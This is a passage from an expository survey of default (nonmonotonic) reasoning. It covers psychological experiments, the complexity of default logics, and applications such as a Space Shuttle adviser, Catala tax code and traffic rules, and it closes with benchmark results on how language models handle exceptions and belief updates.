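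The 1996 paper did not replicate another pilot result. In the pilot, participants were told that animals normally do not fly, that birds normally do, and that ostriches do not. About 90% concluded that other birds fly, but only 53% did when the problem also mentioned that bats fly. In the 1996 paper, 64 people answered problems of the same form about trees and snakes, and 72% drew the expected conclusion without the extra exception, compared with 69% with it. They were more cautious about artificial classes, such as types of cigarette under tax law. If the text also said how many types there were, fewer than half drew the expected conclusion about the types that corresponded to the other birds.

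### Penguins in disguise

Almost everyone says that a penguin does not fly, but they may remember this rather than infer it. To test specificity itself, Marilyn Ford and David Billington replaced the birds with invented plants and animals. Ford (2005) summarises their results in *On Using Human Nonmonotonic Reasoning to Inform Artificial Systems*.

In a problem with no conflict, their 19 students were told that all zillos are small and that small plants are usually found in deserts. All 19 concluded that a particular zillo was likely to be found in a desert. But when the problem had the same structure as the one about penguins, only 7 of the 19 gave the answer that specificity requires. In another study, 2 of 12 did. These samples are small, but they suggest that specificity is not obvious to everyone when the examples are unfamiliar.

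Ford's interviews showed why people reasoned incorrectly. Some would not draw any conclusion from conflicting defaults. Others counted the chains of reasoning on each side, including chains that did not exist, or preferred whichever argument contained the word "all". That preference is a mistake because, even if all zillos are small and small plants usually grow in deserts, it is possible that no zillo grows in a desert.

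Some participants noticed this possibility and reasoned well. Ford identified them with questions such as these:

- All of Jim's friends are Tom's friends, and Tom's friends are usually Fred's friends. Could it be that none of Jim's friends are Fred's friends?
- Mary's friends are usually Ann's friends, and all of Ann's friends are Sue's friends. Could it be that none of Mary's friends are Sue's friends?

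The correct answers are yes and no. Only 4 of 17 undergraduates got both right, compared with 7 of 10 postgraduates and academics. People who got both right tended to give the expected answer to problems like the one about penguins. They based it on the strength of the arguments, not on penguins being a narrower class than birds. They saw that "all penguins are birds, and birds usually fly" is compatible with no penguin flying, which makes it a weaker argument than "penguins usually do not fly".

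This reasoning can settle conflicts that specificity cannot. Suppose Kim belongs to a chess club and a choir. All the club's members are students, and students usually own bicycles, but choir members usually do not. Neither group is part of the other, so specificity does not settle whether Kim owns one. Ford's better reasoners would conclude that Kim probably has no bicycle, because the argument about the chess club has the same weakness as the one about birds. Ford based a logic, System LS, on this idea. It includes the six rules of Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor and grades conclusions by strength.

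### Tests of the formal rules

Niki Pfeifer and Gernot Kleiter tested five of the six rules of Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor, leaving out reflexivity as trivial. They used percentages because words such as "normally" mean different things to different people. In four experiments published in 2005, they gave people the probabilities of the premises and asked for the probability of the conclusion. Practically everyone accepted left logical equivalence, which allows a premise to be replaced by one with the same meaning. For the And rule, about half the answers were within the limits set by probability theory. Few people rated a combination of two things as more probable than either thing alone, a mistake common in other experiments.

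*Nonmonotonicity and Human Probabilistic Reasoning* (Pfeifer and Kleiter, 2007) compared cautious monotony with full monotony. For cautious monotony, one group of students learned that 89% of the guests at a prom wear glasses and 91% wear a black suit, and had to say what percentage of those with glasses wear a black suit. Even if all 9 of every 100 guests without a black suit wear glasses, 80 of the 89 guests with glasses wear one, so the answer is at least about 90%. For full monotony, a second group learned only that 91% wear a black suit. The answer could then be anything from 0% to 100%, because the guests with glasses may all be among the 9% without a suit.

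In the first group, an average of 52% of answers across 14 such problems lay entirely within the correct limits. Pfeifer and Kleiter compare this with the 17% expected from choosing at random among the six ways an answer can relate to the limits. That figure is too low because the upper limit was 100% in ten of the problems, which leaves only three ways. The figure for guessing should be about 29%, and the students still did clearly better than that.

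In the second group, more than half gave a lower limit of 1% or less. They avoided the monotonic inference because they saw that a statement about all the guests guarantees almost nothing about those with glasses. But more than half also gave the percentage in the premise as their upper limit, when the right upper limit was 100%.

Da Silva Neves and colleagues used possibility theory to test the rules. The theory compares situations by how possible they are, without assigning them probabilities. A person accepts "lawyers normally have a large income" if they rate a lawyer with a large income as more possible than a lawyer without one. The participants, 88 students in Toulouse, rated separate descriptions of people without seeing any arguments. The researchers then checked whether those who accepted a rule's premises also tended to accept its conclusion.

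Students' acceptance of the premises correlated modestly with their acceptance of the conclusion for Cut, Or, And, right weakening and cautious monotony, with correlations from about 0.2 to 0.55. The researchers could not compute a correlation for left logical equivalence, because no student accepted both its premises and its conclusion, and about 80% rejected both. People who reject both the premises and the conclusion also count as support for a rule under this method, even though the rule applies only to people who accept the premises.

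The evidence on rational monotony is mixed. The early version of the Toulouse study supported it, but Pfeifer and Kleiter report that the version published in 2002 did not. In 2005, Benferhat, Bonnefon and Da Silva Neves presented the rules as explicit arguments. Their results were inconclusive for rational and cautious monotony but supported the other rules they tested. Content also mattered in the 2002 version, where people's answers fitted full monotony, the rule that defaults are supposed to break, for one of three topics.

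These results moderately support the five rules other than reflexivity as a description of how people reason, and support rational monotony much less. They cannot show whether people think of a default as a claim about normal cases or about high probability, because both interpretations lead to the same six rules.

### Should a logic answer to people?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two aims for a nonmonotonic logic. Some logicians want to describe how people reason, so they count it as an error when a logic predicts conclusions that people don't draw. Most want a standard for good reasoning, and it is less clear why they should change that standard when people's judgments differ from it.

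Pelletier and Elio argue that a theory of default reasoning should fit the conclusions ordinary people draw. Deductive logic has a standard of correctness that does not depend on anyone's opinion, since a valid argument never leads from truth to falsehood. Default reasoning has no such test, because even a good default sometimes leads to a false conclusion. In their view, "correct" can therefore only mean what ordinary people conclude.

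Ford replies that some of people's reasoning is wrong by any standard. Someone who counts a nonexistent chain of reasoning has misread the premises, and deductive logic alone shows that "all" does not make the zillo argument stronger. People may find default reasoning easy only because they jump to conclusions easily. Ford prefers to learn only from people who can justify their answers, and she arrived at System LS this way.

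A defender of ordinary reasoning can say that such mistakes are lapses. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished people's competence, the rules they have internalised, from their performance, which also depends on memory and attention. Da Silva Neves and colleagues note Pollock's similar view that people should follow their internalised rules but sometimes fail to. On this view, human judgement is relevant even though not every answer is right, but theorists need a way to tell lapses from answers that follow the rules. If they class every answer their theory does not predict as a lapse, no data can count against the theory.

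Cohen also observed that psychologists can count errors only after choosing a standard. Pfeifer and Kleiter (2005), in *Towards a Mental Probability Logic*, reject classical logic as that standard, partly because sensibly withdrawing a conclusion would count as an error. They choose a form of probability theory that rules out bets certain to lose. Human judgement helps to select this standard but does not decide each answer, so answers can still fail it, as nearly half of those about the prom did.

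Wheeler, in *Applied Logic without Psychologism*, regards logic as a language for representing things and denies that it provides rules for reasoning. On that view, experiments on people are relevant to a logic only if someone wants to use it to represent how people reason.

Ford's position seems the most reasonable, but it doesn't justify ignoring every unexpected answer. The people who read about the stolen journals had a good reason to doubt the default, which the benchmark answer doesn't reflect. Preferring an argument because it contains "all" has no such defence. The choice between two logics should therefore depend on the reasons behind people's answers, not just on how many people gave each answer.

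Elio and Pelletier's own data also make it harder to define correctness by what ordinary people conclude. Half of their 80 students were asked what they would conclude themselves, and the other half what a robot should conclude. For the problem about the block that was not red, 15% of answers were "can't tell" among students answering for themselves, compared with 28% among those answering for the robot. Elio and Pelletier called this the Asimov effect. If people hold a robot to a different standard from their own, a designer who wants to follow ordinary judgement must still choose which standard to build in.

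## Building systems that draw conclusions by default and act on them

A designer who has decided which conclusions a robot should draw still needs a program that can reach them in time. To conclude that Tweety flies, the program has to find a proof that Tweety is a bird and make sure there is no proof that Tweety does not fly. The second task usually takes more computation.

### The cost of checking consistency

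In first-order logic, a program can list everything that follows from a set of facts by working through all possible proofs, shortest first. It will eventually find a proof of any sentence that follows, but if a sentence doesn't follow, the search may never end. Logicians therefore call the problem of deciding whether a sentence follows semi-decidable.

A program can conclude by default that Tweety flies only if there is no proof that Tweety does not fly. Searching for a million steps without finding such a proof doesn't rule out finding one on the next step. Reiter showed in 1980 that first-order default logic is not even semi-decidable, so no program can confirm every conclusion that the logic supports.

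Most systems avoid endless searches by using a fixed, finite list of individuals, with a separate default for each. Every consistency check then ends, though it may take a very long time. Georg Gottlob and Jonathan Stillman independently worked out how hard this propositional case is in 1992. According to *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* (2010), they showed that deciding whether a theory has an extension, or whether at least one extension contains a given statement, is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and that deciding whether every extension contains the statement is Π₂ᵖ-complete.

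A large sudoku may take a long time to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid quickly. Problems whose solutions are quick to check make up the class NP. In a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem, even checking a proposed solution can be as hard as solving a large sudoku. With 30 defaults, there are over a billion guesses about which ones apply. To check one guess, the program has to test whether various formulas are consistent with it, and each test may need a long search. Even if these tests were instant, the program would still have to search through the guesses. Π₂ᵖ is the complementary class, where the hard part is ruling out every extension that lacks the statement.

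These results describe the worst case, and restricting what the formulas can express often lowers the complexity. In *The Complexity of Reasoning for Fragments of Default Logic*, Beyersdorff, Meier and colleagues (2008) considered every possible choice of logical connectives and found six levels of difficulty for deciding whether an extension exists, from Σ₂ᵖ-complete down to trivial.

### What the cheaper logics give up

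| Method | Cost of a sceptical answer, with finitely many individuals | What the designer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Reiter's default logic | Π₂ᵖ-complete | Nothing |
| Answer set programming | Many guesses, each quick to check | Arbitrary formulas as facts and conditions |
| Rational closure | At most about n² consistency tests for n defaults | Separate extensions, and normal properties of exceptional classes |
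| Nute's defeasible logic | Proportional to the length of the theory | Separate extensions, and facts with "or" |

In its basic form, answer set programming allows only simple statements in rules, with or without "not", so a designer can't state directly that Smith is Amish or Quaker. But checking a guess is fast, because it only requires deleting some rules and applying the others until nothing new follows. Extended versions allow "or" in a rule's conclusion, but this brings back the extra computation.

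Rational closure can be computed without guessing. Its individual consistency tests can be hard, but existing solvers handle such tests well, and the tests are fast if the rules are simple enough. A designer who uses it has to accept the drowning problem, in which an exceptional bird loses all the normal properties of birds.

Nute's logic needs the least computation of the four. Maher's *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* shows that a program can find all of a theory's conclusions in time proportional to the theory's length. The program first rewrites the theory without priorities or defeaters, which makes it longer only by a constant factor. Then, whenever it proves a statement, it deletes that statement from the conditions of every rule, and whenever it finds that a statement is unprovable, it deletes every rule that has it as a condition. Each step shortens the theory,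 and with suitable bookkeeping the program never goes over the same part twice.

The drawbacks of this speed are clearest when defaults conflict. Given one rule for "meet Ann" and an equally strong rule against it, Reiter's logic gives two extensions, which a planner could compare, while Nute's logic gives no conclusion and no alternatives. Nute's logic also has trouble with circular rules. Suppose that Ann comes to dinner if Bob does, that Bob comes if Ann does, and that no other rule is about either of them. An answer set solver concludes that neither is coming. Nute's logic can neither prove that Ann is coming nor establish that this is unprovable, so a rule such as "if Ann comes, we won't eat at home" still blocks the default that we will eat at home.

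Nute's logic stays semi-decidable even in its first-order form because it doesn't look for such circles. But the linear-time result applies only once every rule is about particular individuals. For a related logic, *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) gives linear time in the propositional case and exponential time in general. With 1,000 individuals, a rule with three variables has a billion instances, so writing out the instances can take longer than reasoning with them.

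### From a program to a stable model

Answer set solvers have to write out the rules too. Take a program with one default and one exception:

bird(tweety)

bird(polly)

penguin(polly)

flies(X) ← bird(X), not abnormal(X)

abnormal(X) ← penguin(X)

The first stage, grounding, replaces X with each name in turn. This gives four rules:

flies(tweety) ← bird(tweety), not abnormal(tweety)

flies(polly) ← bird(polly), not abnormal(polly)

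abnormal(tweety) ← penguin(tweety)

abnormal(polly) ← penguin(polly)

The grounder then simplifies the rules. Nothing in the program could make Tweety a penguin, so the grounder drops the third rule. Polly is a penguin, so the fourth rule makes abnormal(polly) a fact, which removes the rule for Polly's flying. No remaining rule could make Tweety abnormal, so flies(tweety) also becomes a fact. In this case, simplification alone produces the only stable model, which contains abnormal(polly) and flies(tweety) along with the three original facts.

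The solver has something to do if the program leaves a question open. Suppose we add that Tweety is either a penguin or a parrot:

penguin(tweety) ← not parrot(tweety)

parrot(tweety) ← not penguin(tweety)

The solver now picks an undecided statement, say penguin(tweety), and assumes it is true. Tweety is then abnormal, and no remaining rule can make Tweety fly. The rule for parrot(tweety) is blocked, which supports the assumption, so this is a stable model. The solver then goes back and assumes that penguin(tweety) is false. Tweety is now a parrot and flies, and this is a second stable model.

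A designer can also add a constraint that discards any model in which Tweety doesn't fly. Only the parrot branch then remains. Planning works the same way, except that the program chooses among possible actions instead of between "penguin" and "parrot", and the constraint discards any plan that doesn't reach the goal.

### An adviser for the Space Shuttle

Maher complained that the more expressive nonmonotonic languages had "not led to any practical applications in non-monotonic reasoning". A possible counterexample is the USA-Advisor, an answer set program for the Space Shuttle's Reaction Control System, which manoeuvred the craft in orbit. The Reaction Control System had fuel and oxidiser tanks, jets, valves and control electronics. To prepare for a manoeuvre, the crew or a computer had to open and close the right valves.

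If some parts had failed, the usual sequence might not work. There were too many combinations of faults for anyone to prepare a procedure for each, according to *Improving DPLL Solver Performance with Domain-Specific Heuristics* (2011), so ground controllers had to work one out by hand. The adviser did this from a model of the plumbing and circuits. Programs of this kind use a default to express that things stay as they are:

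open(V, T+1) ← open(V, T), not closed(V, T+1)

A valve V that is open at one step is still open at the next, unless something shows that it is closed.

The adviser could find a plan however many faults there were. In tests, it took 11 seconds on average and one to two minutes for hard cases, as Marcello Balduccini reported in a talk that *AppLP* (2017) summarises. This would have been fast enough for a controller who would otherwise have had to study the problem by hand.

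However, the speed depended heavily on the solver. *SPARC* (2013) compares two solvers on a later version, USA-Smart, which looked for better plans. USA-Smart had over 1,200 rules that a solver may use only if it can't find a plan without them, and each solution needed fewer than nine of them.

| Test case | First solver (seconds) | Second solver (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.0 | 74 |
| 2 | 11.6 | 34 |
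| 3 | 6.0 | 8,907 |
| 4 | 30.5 | 22,790 |

The second solver needed over six hours for the last case. The first solver tried small sets of special rules before larger ones, which partly explains its advantage. Someone who relies on such a system therefore can't judge from a few quick runs how long the next run will take.

The original adviser also treated all faults alike. Its developers added probabilities after learning that some faults were more likely than others. The Shuttle last flew in 2011, so neither version is still in use.

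### Tax and benefit law in Catala

Statutes often state a general rule first and the exceptions many paragraphs later. Section 121 of the US tax code, for example, exempts up to $250,000 of the gain from selling one's home, and a later paragraph raises this limit to $500,000 for certain married couples. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language built around this structure. Programmers and lawyers go through a statute together and write the code for each paragraph directly beneath it.

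In Catala, a quantity has a general definition and any number of exceptions. *CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) gives the example of an imaginary tax with a general rate of 20%. The rate is 10% for households that earn no more than $10,000, and 15% for households with three or more children. If no exception applies, the program uses the general rate. If exactly one applies, it uses that one. If two apply, it stops and reports a conflict, even if both would give the same rate.

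| Income | Children | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 1 | 20% |
| $8,000 | 1 | 10% |
| $50,000 | 4 | 15% |
| $8,000 | 4 | Conflict |

If we wrote the two exceptions as normal defaults, Reiter's logic would give the last household two extensions, one for each rate. A tax office can't send two bills, so it makes sense to stop and ask a lawyer which exception takes priority. The programmer can then mark one as an exception to the other.

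Merigoux and colleagues first let programs work out priorities as they ran, but this made the language "nearly impossible to explain". They found that fixed priorities were enough for all the statutes they looked at.

Catala also leaves out much of what default logic was for. If a calculation needs the number of children and nobody has supplied it, the program stops rather than assuming that there are fewer than three because it has no information to the contrary. (Yes-or-no conditions, however, count as false unless some rule makes them true.) Catala therefore uses defaults mainly to organise rules and exceptions, not to fill gaps in what is known about a household. This avoids the computationally demanding consistency checks, and it is also the right policy for a benefits office, which can ask the household for the missing information.

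Merigoux and colleagues wrote the rules for French family benefits in Catala and compared their code with OpenFisca, the software behind an official online simulator. The comparison showed that OpenFisca had left out an exception under which the income cap does not apply to families with one child in overseas territories. Its developers corrected the mistake after the team reported it.

The French housing benefits were a larger test. Merigoux (2022) reports 106 pages of legal texts, 7,000 lines of code and one and a half to two months' work for one person. Goutagny and colleagues then checked the part about rented housing with a program that looks for untested cases. It runs the code on one household, records which conditions determined the result, and uses a solver to find a household that would change one of them. In the imaginary tax, for instance, it could go from a household with $8,000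 and one child to one with $8,000 and four children, and so find the conflict.

In under seven hours, the program generated 186,390 test cases and found one conflict. One exception covers people who share a flat and another covers people who rent a single bedroom, so both apply to someone who shares a rented bedroom. Merigoux had already found this conflict by hand and asked the authorities how to resolve it, but they thought the case unlikely and gave no ruling. So neither the code nor the law yet settles which exception applies to such a person, and a program that picked one without reporting the conflict would have hidden the problem.

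Catala can't detect a misreading of the law that produces a definite answer. Merigoux and colleagues hoped that lawyers would notice such errors, so they reversed an inequality in some code and showed it to 18 French law students who had never programmed. After a short introduction and a discussion, seven students said they could certify that the code implemented the law exactly, but only two of them had spotted the bug. Merigoux and colleagues found this very encouraging, but it seems more worrying that five students were ready to certify faulty code, although they had little training and the statute was American.

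COHUBICOL's *Catala*, an assessment by a research project on law and computing, points out that programmers usually have no power to decide what a law means. Courts may also reinterpret a law whose text hasn't changed, so someone has to keep revising the code. The Catala language's own handbook advises caution about automating anything other than taxes and social benefits.

Catala was still under active development in May 2026, according to code.gouv.fr, but OCaml's *package catala* calls it a research project with an unstable compiler. The housing-benefit code is a replica that the *Rules, Computation and Politics* researchers wrote because they had no access to Cristal, the program that calculates the actual payments. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* reports that the French tax authority was moving its production system to a new tool, Mlang, rather than Catala.

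### Overtaking in Queensland

Traffic rules have exceptions too, and an automated vehicle has to apply them without a lawyer at hand. Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic Rule Formalization for Autonomous Vehicle*, translate an overtaking rule from Queensland, Australia, into a version of defeasible logic that can also express obligations, prohibitions and permissions. Australians drive on the left and normally overtake on the right. A simplified version of the rule might be:

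overtaking ⇒ forbidden to pass on the left

overtaking, vehicle ahead is signalling and turning right, safe to pass ⇒ permitted to pass on the left

The second rule has priority over the first, so nobody has to rewrite the general prohibition when legislators add another exception. Keeping "forbidden" separate from "false" also helps. If a car passes on the left when it shouldn't, the program can record both the prohibition and the violation without a contradiction.

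The phrase "safe to pass" is hard to apply because it is vague. Bhuiyan and colleagues count vague terms and exceptions as the two main problems with such rules. The logic determines what follows if passing is safe, but someone has to decide what gap and speed count as safe, and a sensor has to measure them. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) adds that people may understand and follow traffic rules in ways that go beyond what the rules specify.

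The overtaking rule is a research demonstration. *Mind the Gaps* also describes a framework that automatically checks automated vehicles' behaviour against Queensland's rules. Checking is easier than driving because a program that reviews a recorded journey can take as long as it needs. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) favours keeping the rules separate from the part of the vehicle that makes decisions, so that different vehicles can use the same rules.

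### Believing that a mushroom is edible

Even a correct default conclusion may be a poor basis for action. Suppose that 98% of the mushrooms of a certain kind are edible. "These mushrooms are edible" is then a good default, at least as reliable as many that people use every day. Suppose also that eating an edible one is worth 1, eating a poisonous one is worth −1,000, and leaving it alone is worth 0. The expected value of eating one is

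0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−1,000) = −19.02.

So it is better to leave the mushroom. If p is the probability that it is edible, eating it is worthwhile only if p − 1,000(1 − p) is above 0, so p must be above 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999.

The same evidence can be enough for another action. Someone labelling a photograph of the mushroom "edible" might gain 1 if the label is right and lose 1 if it is wrong, so the expected value is 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. A program that stores only the belief "edible" can't treat the two cases differently. It also needs the probability, or at least a warning that the belief isn't reliable enough to justify eating the mushroom.

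It is simpler to say that someone believes the mushroom is edible but shouldn't eat it than to raise the standard for belief whenever more is at stake, as Kyburg does. The person may be labelling the photograph and considering the mushroom for lunch at the same moment, and those two tasks would set different standards for the same belief.

### Defaults adopted for safety

People often follow a default that they think is usually false. Gun owners learn to treat every gun as loaded, and a sensible forager treats an unidentified mushroom as poisonous, even if most are not. Such a default is useful because mistakes in one direction are much worse than mistakes in the other.

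A designer should make the conclusion of a default like this an action and not a belief. For example:

mushroom(x) : ¬identifiedAsSafe(x) / doNotEat(x)

If the program instead concluded "x is poisonous", it might reason further from that conclusion. It would then call an ambulance if it were told that somebody ate the same kind of mushroom yesterday.

The choice of negation matters as well. Gelfond and Lifschitz discuss an example, which they credit to McCarthy, about a bus at a railway crossing. A programmer might write either of these rules:

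cross ← not train

cross ← ¬train

Under the first rule, the bus crosses if the program can't show that a train is coming, even when that is because fog hides the track. The second rule uses a stronger negation, which requires evidence that no train is coming, so the bus waits in fog. The first kind of rule is fine for an airline schedule, because the schedule is nearly complete and a mistake does little harm.

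A system can also be too cautious. A vehicle that stopped whenever it couldn't rule out an obstacle would never get anywhere.

### When to look first

A system can often find out more before deciding whether to act. Suppose a perfect test would show whether the mushroom is poisonous. The forager would then eat it in 98% of cases and leave it in the rest, for an expected value of 0.98. Without the test, the best choice is to leave the mushroom, which has a value of 0. The test is therefore worth doing if it reduces the expected value by less than 0.98.

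An imperfect test may be worth much less. Suppose it passes every edible mushroom but also passes a fraction m of the poisonous ones. If the forager eats whatever passes, the expected value is

0.98 − 0.02 × m × 1,000 = 0.98 − 20m.

If the test misses one poisonous mushroom in 100, this is 0.78, so the test is still useful. If it misses one in ten, the result is −1.02, and the forager should leave the mushroom even if it passes, so there is no reason to test it. The break-even miss rate is 4.9%.

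Information is therefore worth having only if it could change what someone does. The photographer from the earlier example would still use the label "edible" after a pass, so the test could help only by catching the 2% of labels that are wrong. If a correct "poisonous" label were as valuable as a correct "edible" one, the test would be worth at most 0.04.

### Decisions without numbers

These calculations need numerical probabilities and values, and people may have neither. They may know only that a fresh egg is more likely than a rotten one, and that a large omelette is better than a small one. Qualitative decision theory studies how to choose actions using rankings like these. It suits default reasoning because preferential models and rational closure also rank situations without measuring them.

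*Decision-Making under Ordinal Preferences and Comparative Uncertainty* (Dubois, Fargier and Prade, 2013) examines what seems the most natural method for comparing two actions. An agent prefers the first action if the situations in which it has the better result are together more likely than those in which the second does.

With ordinary probabilities, this method can lead in a circle. Dubois and colleagues show this with six situations, but three are enough. Suppose that sun, cloud and rain are equally likely, and that a family ranks three outings from 3 (best) to 1 (worst) in each kind of weather:

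| Outing | Sun | Cloud | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Castle | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Museum | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The beach is better than the castle in sun and rain, the castle is better than the museum in sun and cloud, and the museum is better than the beach in cloud and rain. Whichever the family chooses, another option has a two-thirds probability of being better, so they would always have a reason to switch.

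The circles disappear if plausibility works as it does in default reasoning, where a group of situations is as plausible as its most plausible member. Dubois and colleagues then prove a kind of converse. They assume the method of comparison and most of the statistician Leonard Savage's standard conditions on rational choice, including that the choice between two actions should not depend on situations in which they have the same result. They add a condition that one action should be at least as good as another if it is at least as good in one set of situations and equally good in the rest. These assumptions imply that the person's judgements of plausibility obey the six rules of Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor. Requiring rational monotony as well leaves a single ranking of situations.

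The resulting decisions are poor, which weakens the support this seems to give the six rules. With a single ranking, a person acts as if things were certain to be as normal as possible. An edible mushroom is more normal than a poisonous one, and eating is better if the mushroom is edible, so the person eats it. They do so whether the poison would cause a stomach ache or death, because the method uses only the order of the outcomes. If the six rules hold without a single ranking, many situations can't be compared, and the method often gives no advice.

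Savage's omelette example shows the same fault with lower stakes. A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The table ranks the results from 1 (worst) to 6 (best).

| Action | If the egg is fresh | If the egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | 6 (six-egg omelette) | 1 (nothing to eat) |
| Break it into a cup first | 5 (six-egg omelette, cup to wash) | 3 (five-egg omelette, cup to wash) |
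| Throw it away | 2 (five-egg omelette, good egg wasted) | 4 (five-egg omelette) |

The method recommends the bowl if a fresh egg is more plausible, and throwing the egg away if a rotten one is. If the two are equally plausible, all three actions tie. The method never favours the cup, which most cooks would use when in doubt. Dubois and colleagues remark that this would lead to "many starving days".

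They prefer a more cautious method that Dubois and Prade proposed in 1995. When the cook has no idea whether the egg is fresh, the method compares the worst result of each action. These are 1 for the bowl, 3 for the cup and 2 for throwing the egg away, so the cook should use the cup. When some situations are more surprising than others, the method gives less weight to bad results in the surprising ones. For each situation, it takes the value of the result or the degree of surprise, whichever is higher. The action's score is the lowest of these numbers across all situations.

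Suppose a fresh egg has a surprise of 0. If a rotten egg has a surprise of 2, the bowl scores 2 and the cup 3, so the cook should use the cup. If a rotten egg has a surprise of 6, the bowl scores 6 and the cup 5, and the cook can use the bowl.

To use this method, the cook has to put surprise and value on the same scale, which means judging whether finding a rotten egg is more surprising than losing the omelette is bad. This is less demanding than giving exact probabilities, but more demanding than ranking surprise and value separately. The result shows that a sensible-looking way to turn default conclusions into actions can fail badly. It doesn't rule out every purely qualitative method, and Dubois and colleagues leave open whether a better one exists.

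### Adding probabilities to defaults

If probabilities are available, a designer can add them and keep the defaults. *Probabilistic reasoning with answer sets* (2008) presents P-log, a language for doing this. The designer writes an ordinary answer set program and declares certain facts random. Each way of settling those facts leads to a possible world, which is a stable model of the program. A world's probability is the product of the probabilities of its random choices. When an observation rules out some worlds, the program divides the probabilities of the rest by their total.

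The developers applied P-log to the Space Shuttle once they had estimates of how often different parts failed. The original adviser could find sets of faults that would explain an unexpected observation, and P-log made it possible to find the most probable set.

A small invented case shows how this works. Fuel reaches a jet unless a valve is stuck or a pipe leaks:

fuel ← not stuck, not leak

Let the probability of a stuck valve be 0.01 and that of a leak 0.001, independently of each other. There are four possible worlds. If no fuel reaches the jet, this rules out the world without faults, and three remain:

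| World | Probability before the observation | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|
| Valve stuck, no leak | 0.00999 | 0.909 |
| Leak, valve not stuck | 0.00099 | 0.090 |
| Both | 0.00001 | 0.001 |

The rules can also determine which probabilities apply. For example, a designer could set the probability that a valve is stuck at 0.01 by default, and higher for valves from a faulty batch. If a valve turns out to be from that batch, the program withdraws the first figure and uses the second.

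Twenty parts that may each be working or broken give over a million possible worlds, so a program that lists them all soon becomes too slow as parts are added. In P-log, this computation is in addition to that of finding stable models.

The best action depends on the possible losses as well as on which diagnosis is most probable. Suppose that working the valve back and forth carries a loss of 1 and cures a stuck valve, but causes a further loss of 100 if there is a leak. Taking fuel from another tank carries a loss of 5 and works in every case. The probability of a leak is about 0.091, so the expected loss from working the valve is 1 + 9.1 = 10.1, compared with 5 for using the other tank. The controllers should therefore use the other tank, even though they should believe that the valve is stuck.

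## How well language models handle exceptions

People wrote the defaults for the Space Shuttle, French benefits and Queensland's roads in a formal language. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, has no such list. Its training text contains many sentences about birds and about exceptions such as penguins, but this may not be enough to teach it when to draw a conclusion and when to withdraw it, in which case it would need help from an explicit logic.

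### Single inferences

Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 models from 2024 or earlier on 20 patterns of inference from the literature on nonmonotonic logic. In one pattern, the question is whether we can defeasibly infer that Mary is not an adult, given that adults have driving licences and she has none. The models could answer only "yes" or "no". Each pattern had 20 examples about familiar things and 20 about invented kinds such as "zarpies", which no model could have memorised facts about.

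On 15 patterns that Kirkpatrick and Sterken regarded as uncontroversial, Claude 3 Opus agreed with the experts 96.5% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.0%. The models' answers about invented kinds closely tracked their answers about familiar ones, so they were doing more than recalling facts. Even in 2024, the best models could make most of these one-step inferences without an explicit logic.

The models generally did worse when told to reason step by step. Among those that scored above 75%, accuracy fell by an average of 11 points, although one version of GPT-4o gained 17. In their written steps, some models treated an exception as a counterexample to the generalisation, or rejected a default because it was not true often enough.

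Many models also failed to distinguish defaults from strict generalisations. "Chuck is cute" does not follow deductively from "cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat", but on average the models classified such inferences as deductively valid about 75% of the time. They did so just as often when the premise was "all cats are cute".

Part of this evidence is weaker than it looks. In another pattern, the premises are that all birds fly, that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety does not fly. The question is whether it follows deductively that Tweety flies. Kirkpatrick and Sterken count "yes" as the right answer, but it is right only because the premises contradict each other and every sentence follows from a contradiction. Only 7% of answers were "yes", but a model that answers "no" may still understand "all" correctly.

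The "uncontroversial" patterns also favor some logics over others. The expected answer about Mary is that she is not an adult. As with Sue the doctor, Poole's hypotheses support this conclusion but Reiter's default does not. In another pattern, dogs have four legs and are hairy, and the expected answer is that Fido, a three-legged dog, is hairy. Rational closure does not support this conclusion because of the drowning problem. A model that followed Reiter's logic or rational closure exactly would therefore lose marks.

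### Updates that support and updates that defeat

A reasoner also has to withdraw conclusions it has already drawn. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, August 2026) tests this with conversations in which new facts arrive one at a time. A program generates the conversations and works out the right answer after each update. It gives things made-up names, such as "Kitylu", so that a model can't answer from memory.

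A short conversation of this kind might begin with three premises: the Kitylu is red, red objects are generally cubic, and cubic objects are generally heavy. When asked whether the Kitylu is heavy, the model should say "yes". The model might then be told that the Kitylu is not cubic and have to answer again with "yes", "no" or "unknown". Other conversations are about class hierarchies, such as animals, birds and penguins.

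Sadhu and colleagues ran 900 conversations with nine models. They tested one model both with and without extended thinking, in which a model writes out long working before it answers, making ten set-ups in total. For cases where the model's previous answer was "yes", they compared its accuracy after an update that supported the conclusion with its accuracy after one that defeated it. The table gives the results for five of the ten set-ups.

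| Model | Chains of defaults: supporting | Chains of defaults: defeating | Hierarchies: supporting | Hierarchies: defeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 95.8% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.4% | 90.7% | 93.5% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 30.7% | 91.8% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, extended thinking | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.3% | 90.8% |

Most models handled supporting updates much better than defeating ones. Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias, after the human tendency to resist evidence against one's beliefs. Extended thinking helped Qwen3-32B, cutting the gap between the two on chains of defaults from 67 points to less than one, though partly because accuracy on supporting updates also fell. In contrast, step-by-step instructions had hurt many of the older models.

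In the conversations about chains of defaults, models also had to say whether each update strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4% of the defeating updates as weakening, but gave the right answer about the conclusion after only 20.3% of them. According to Sadhu and colleagues, several models correctly identify an update as counting against a conclusion but fail to revise the conclusion.

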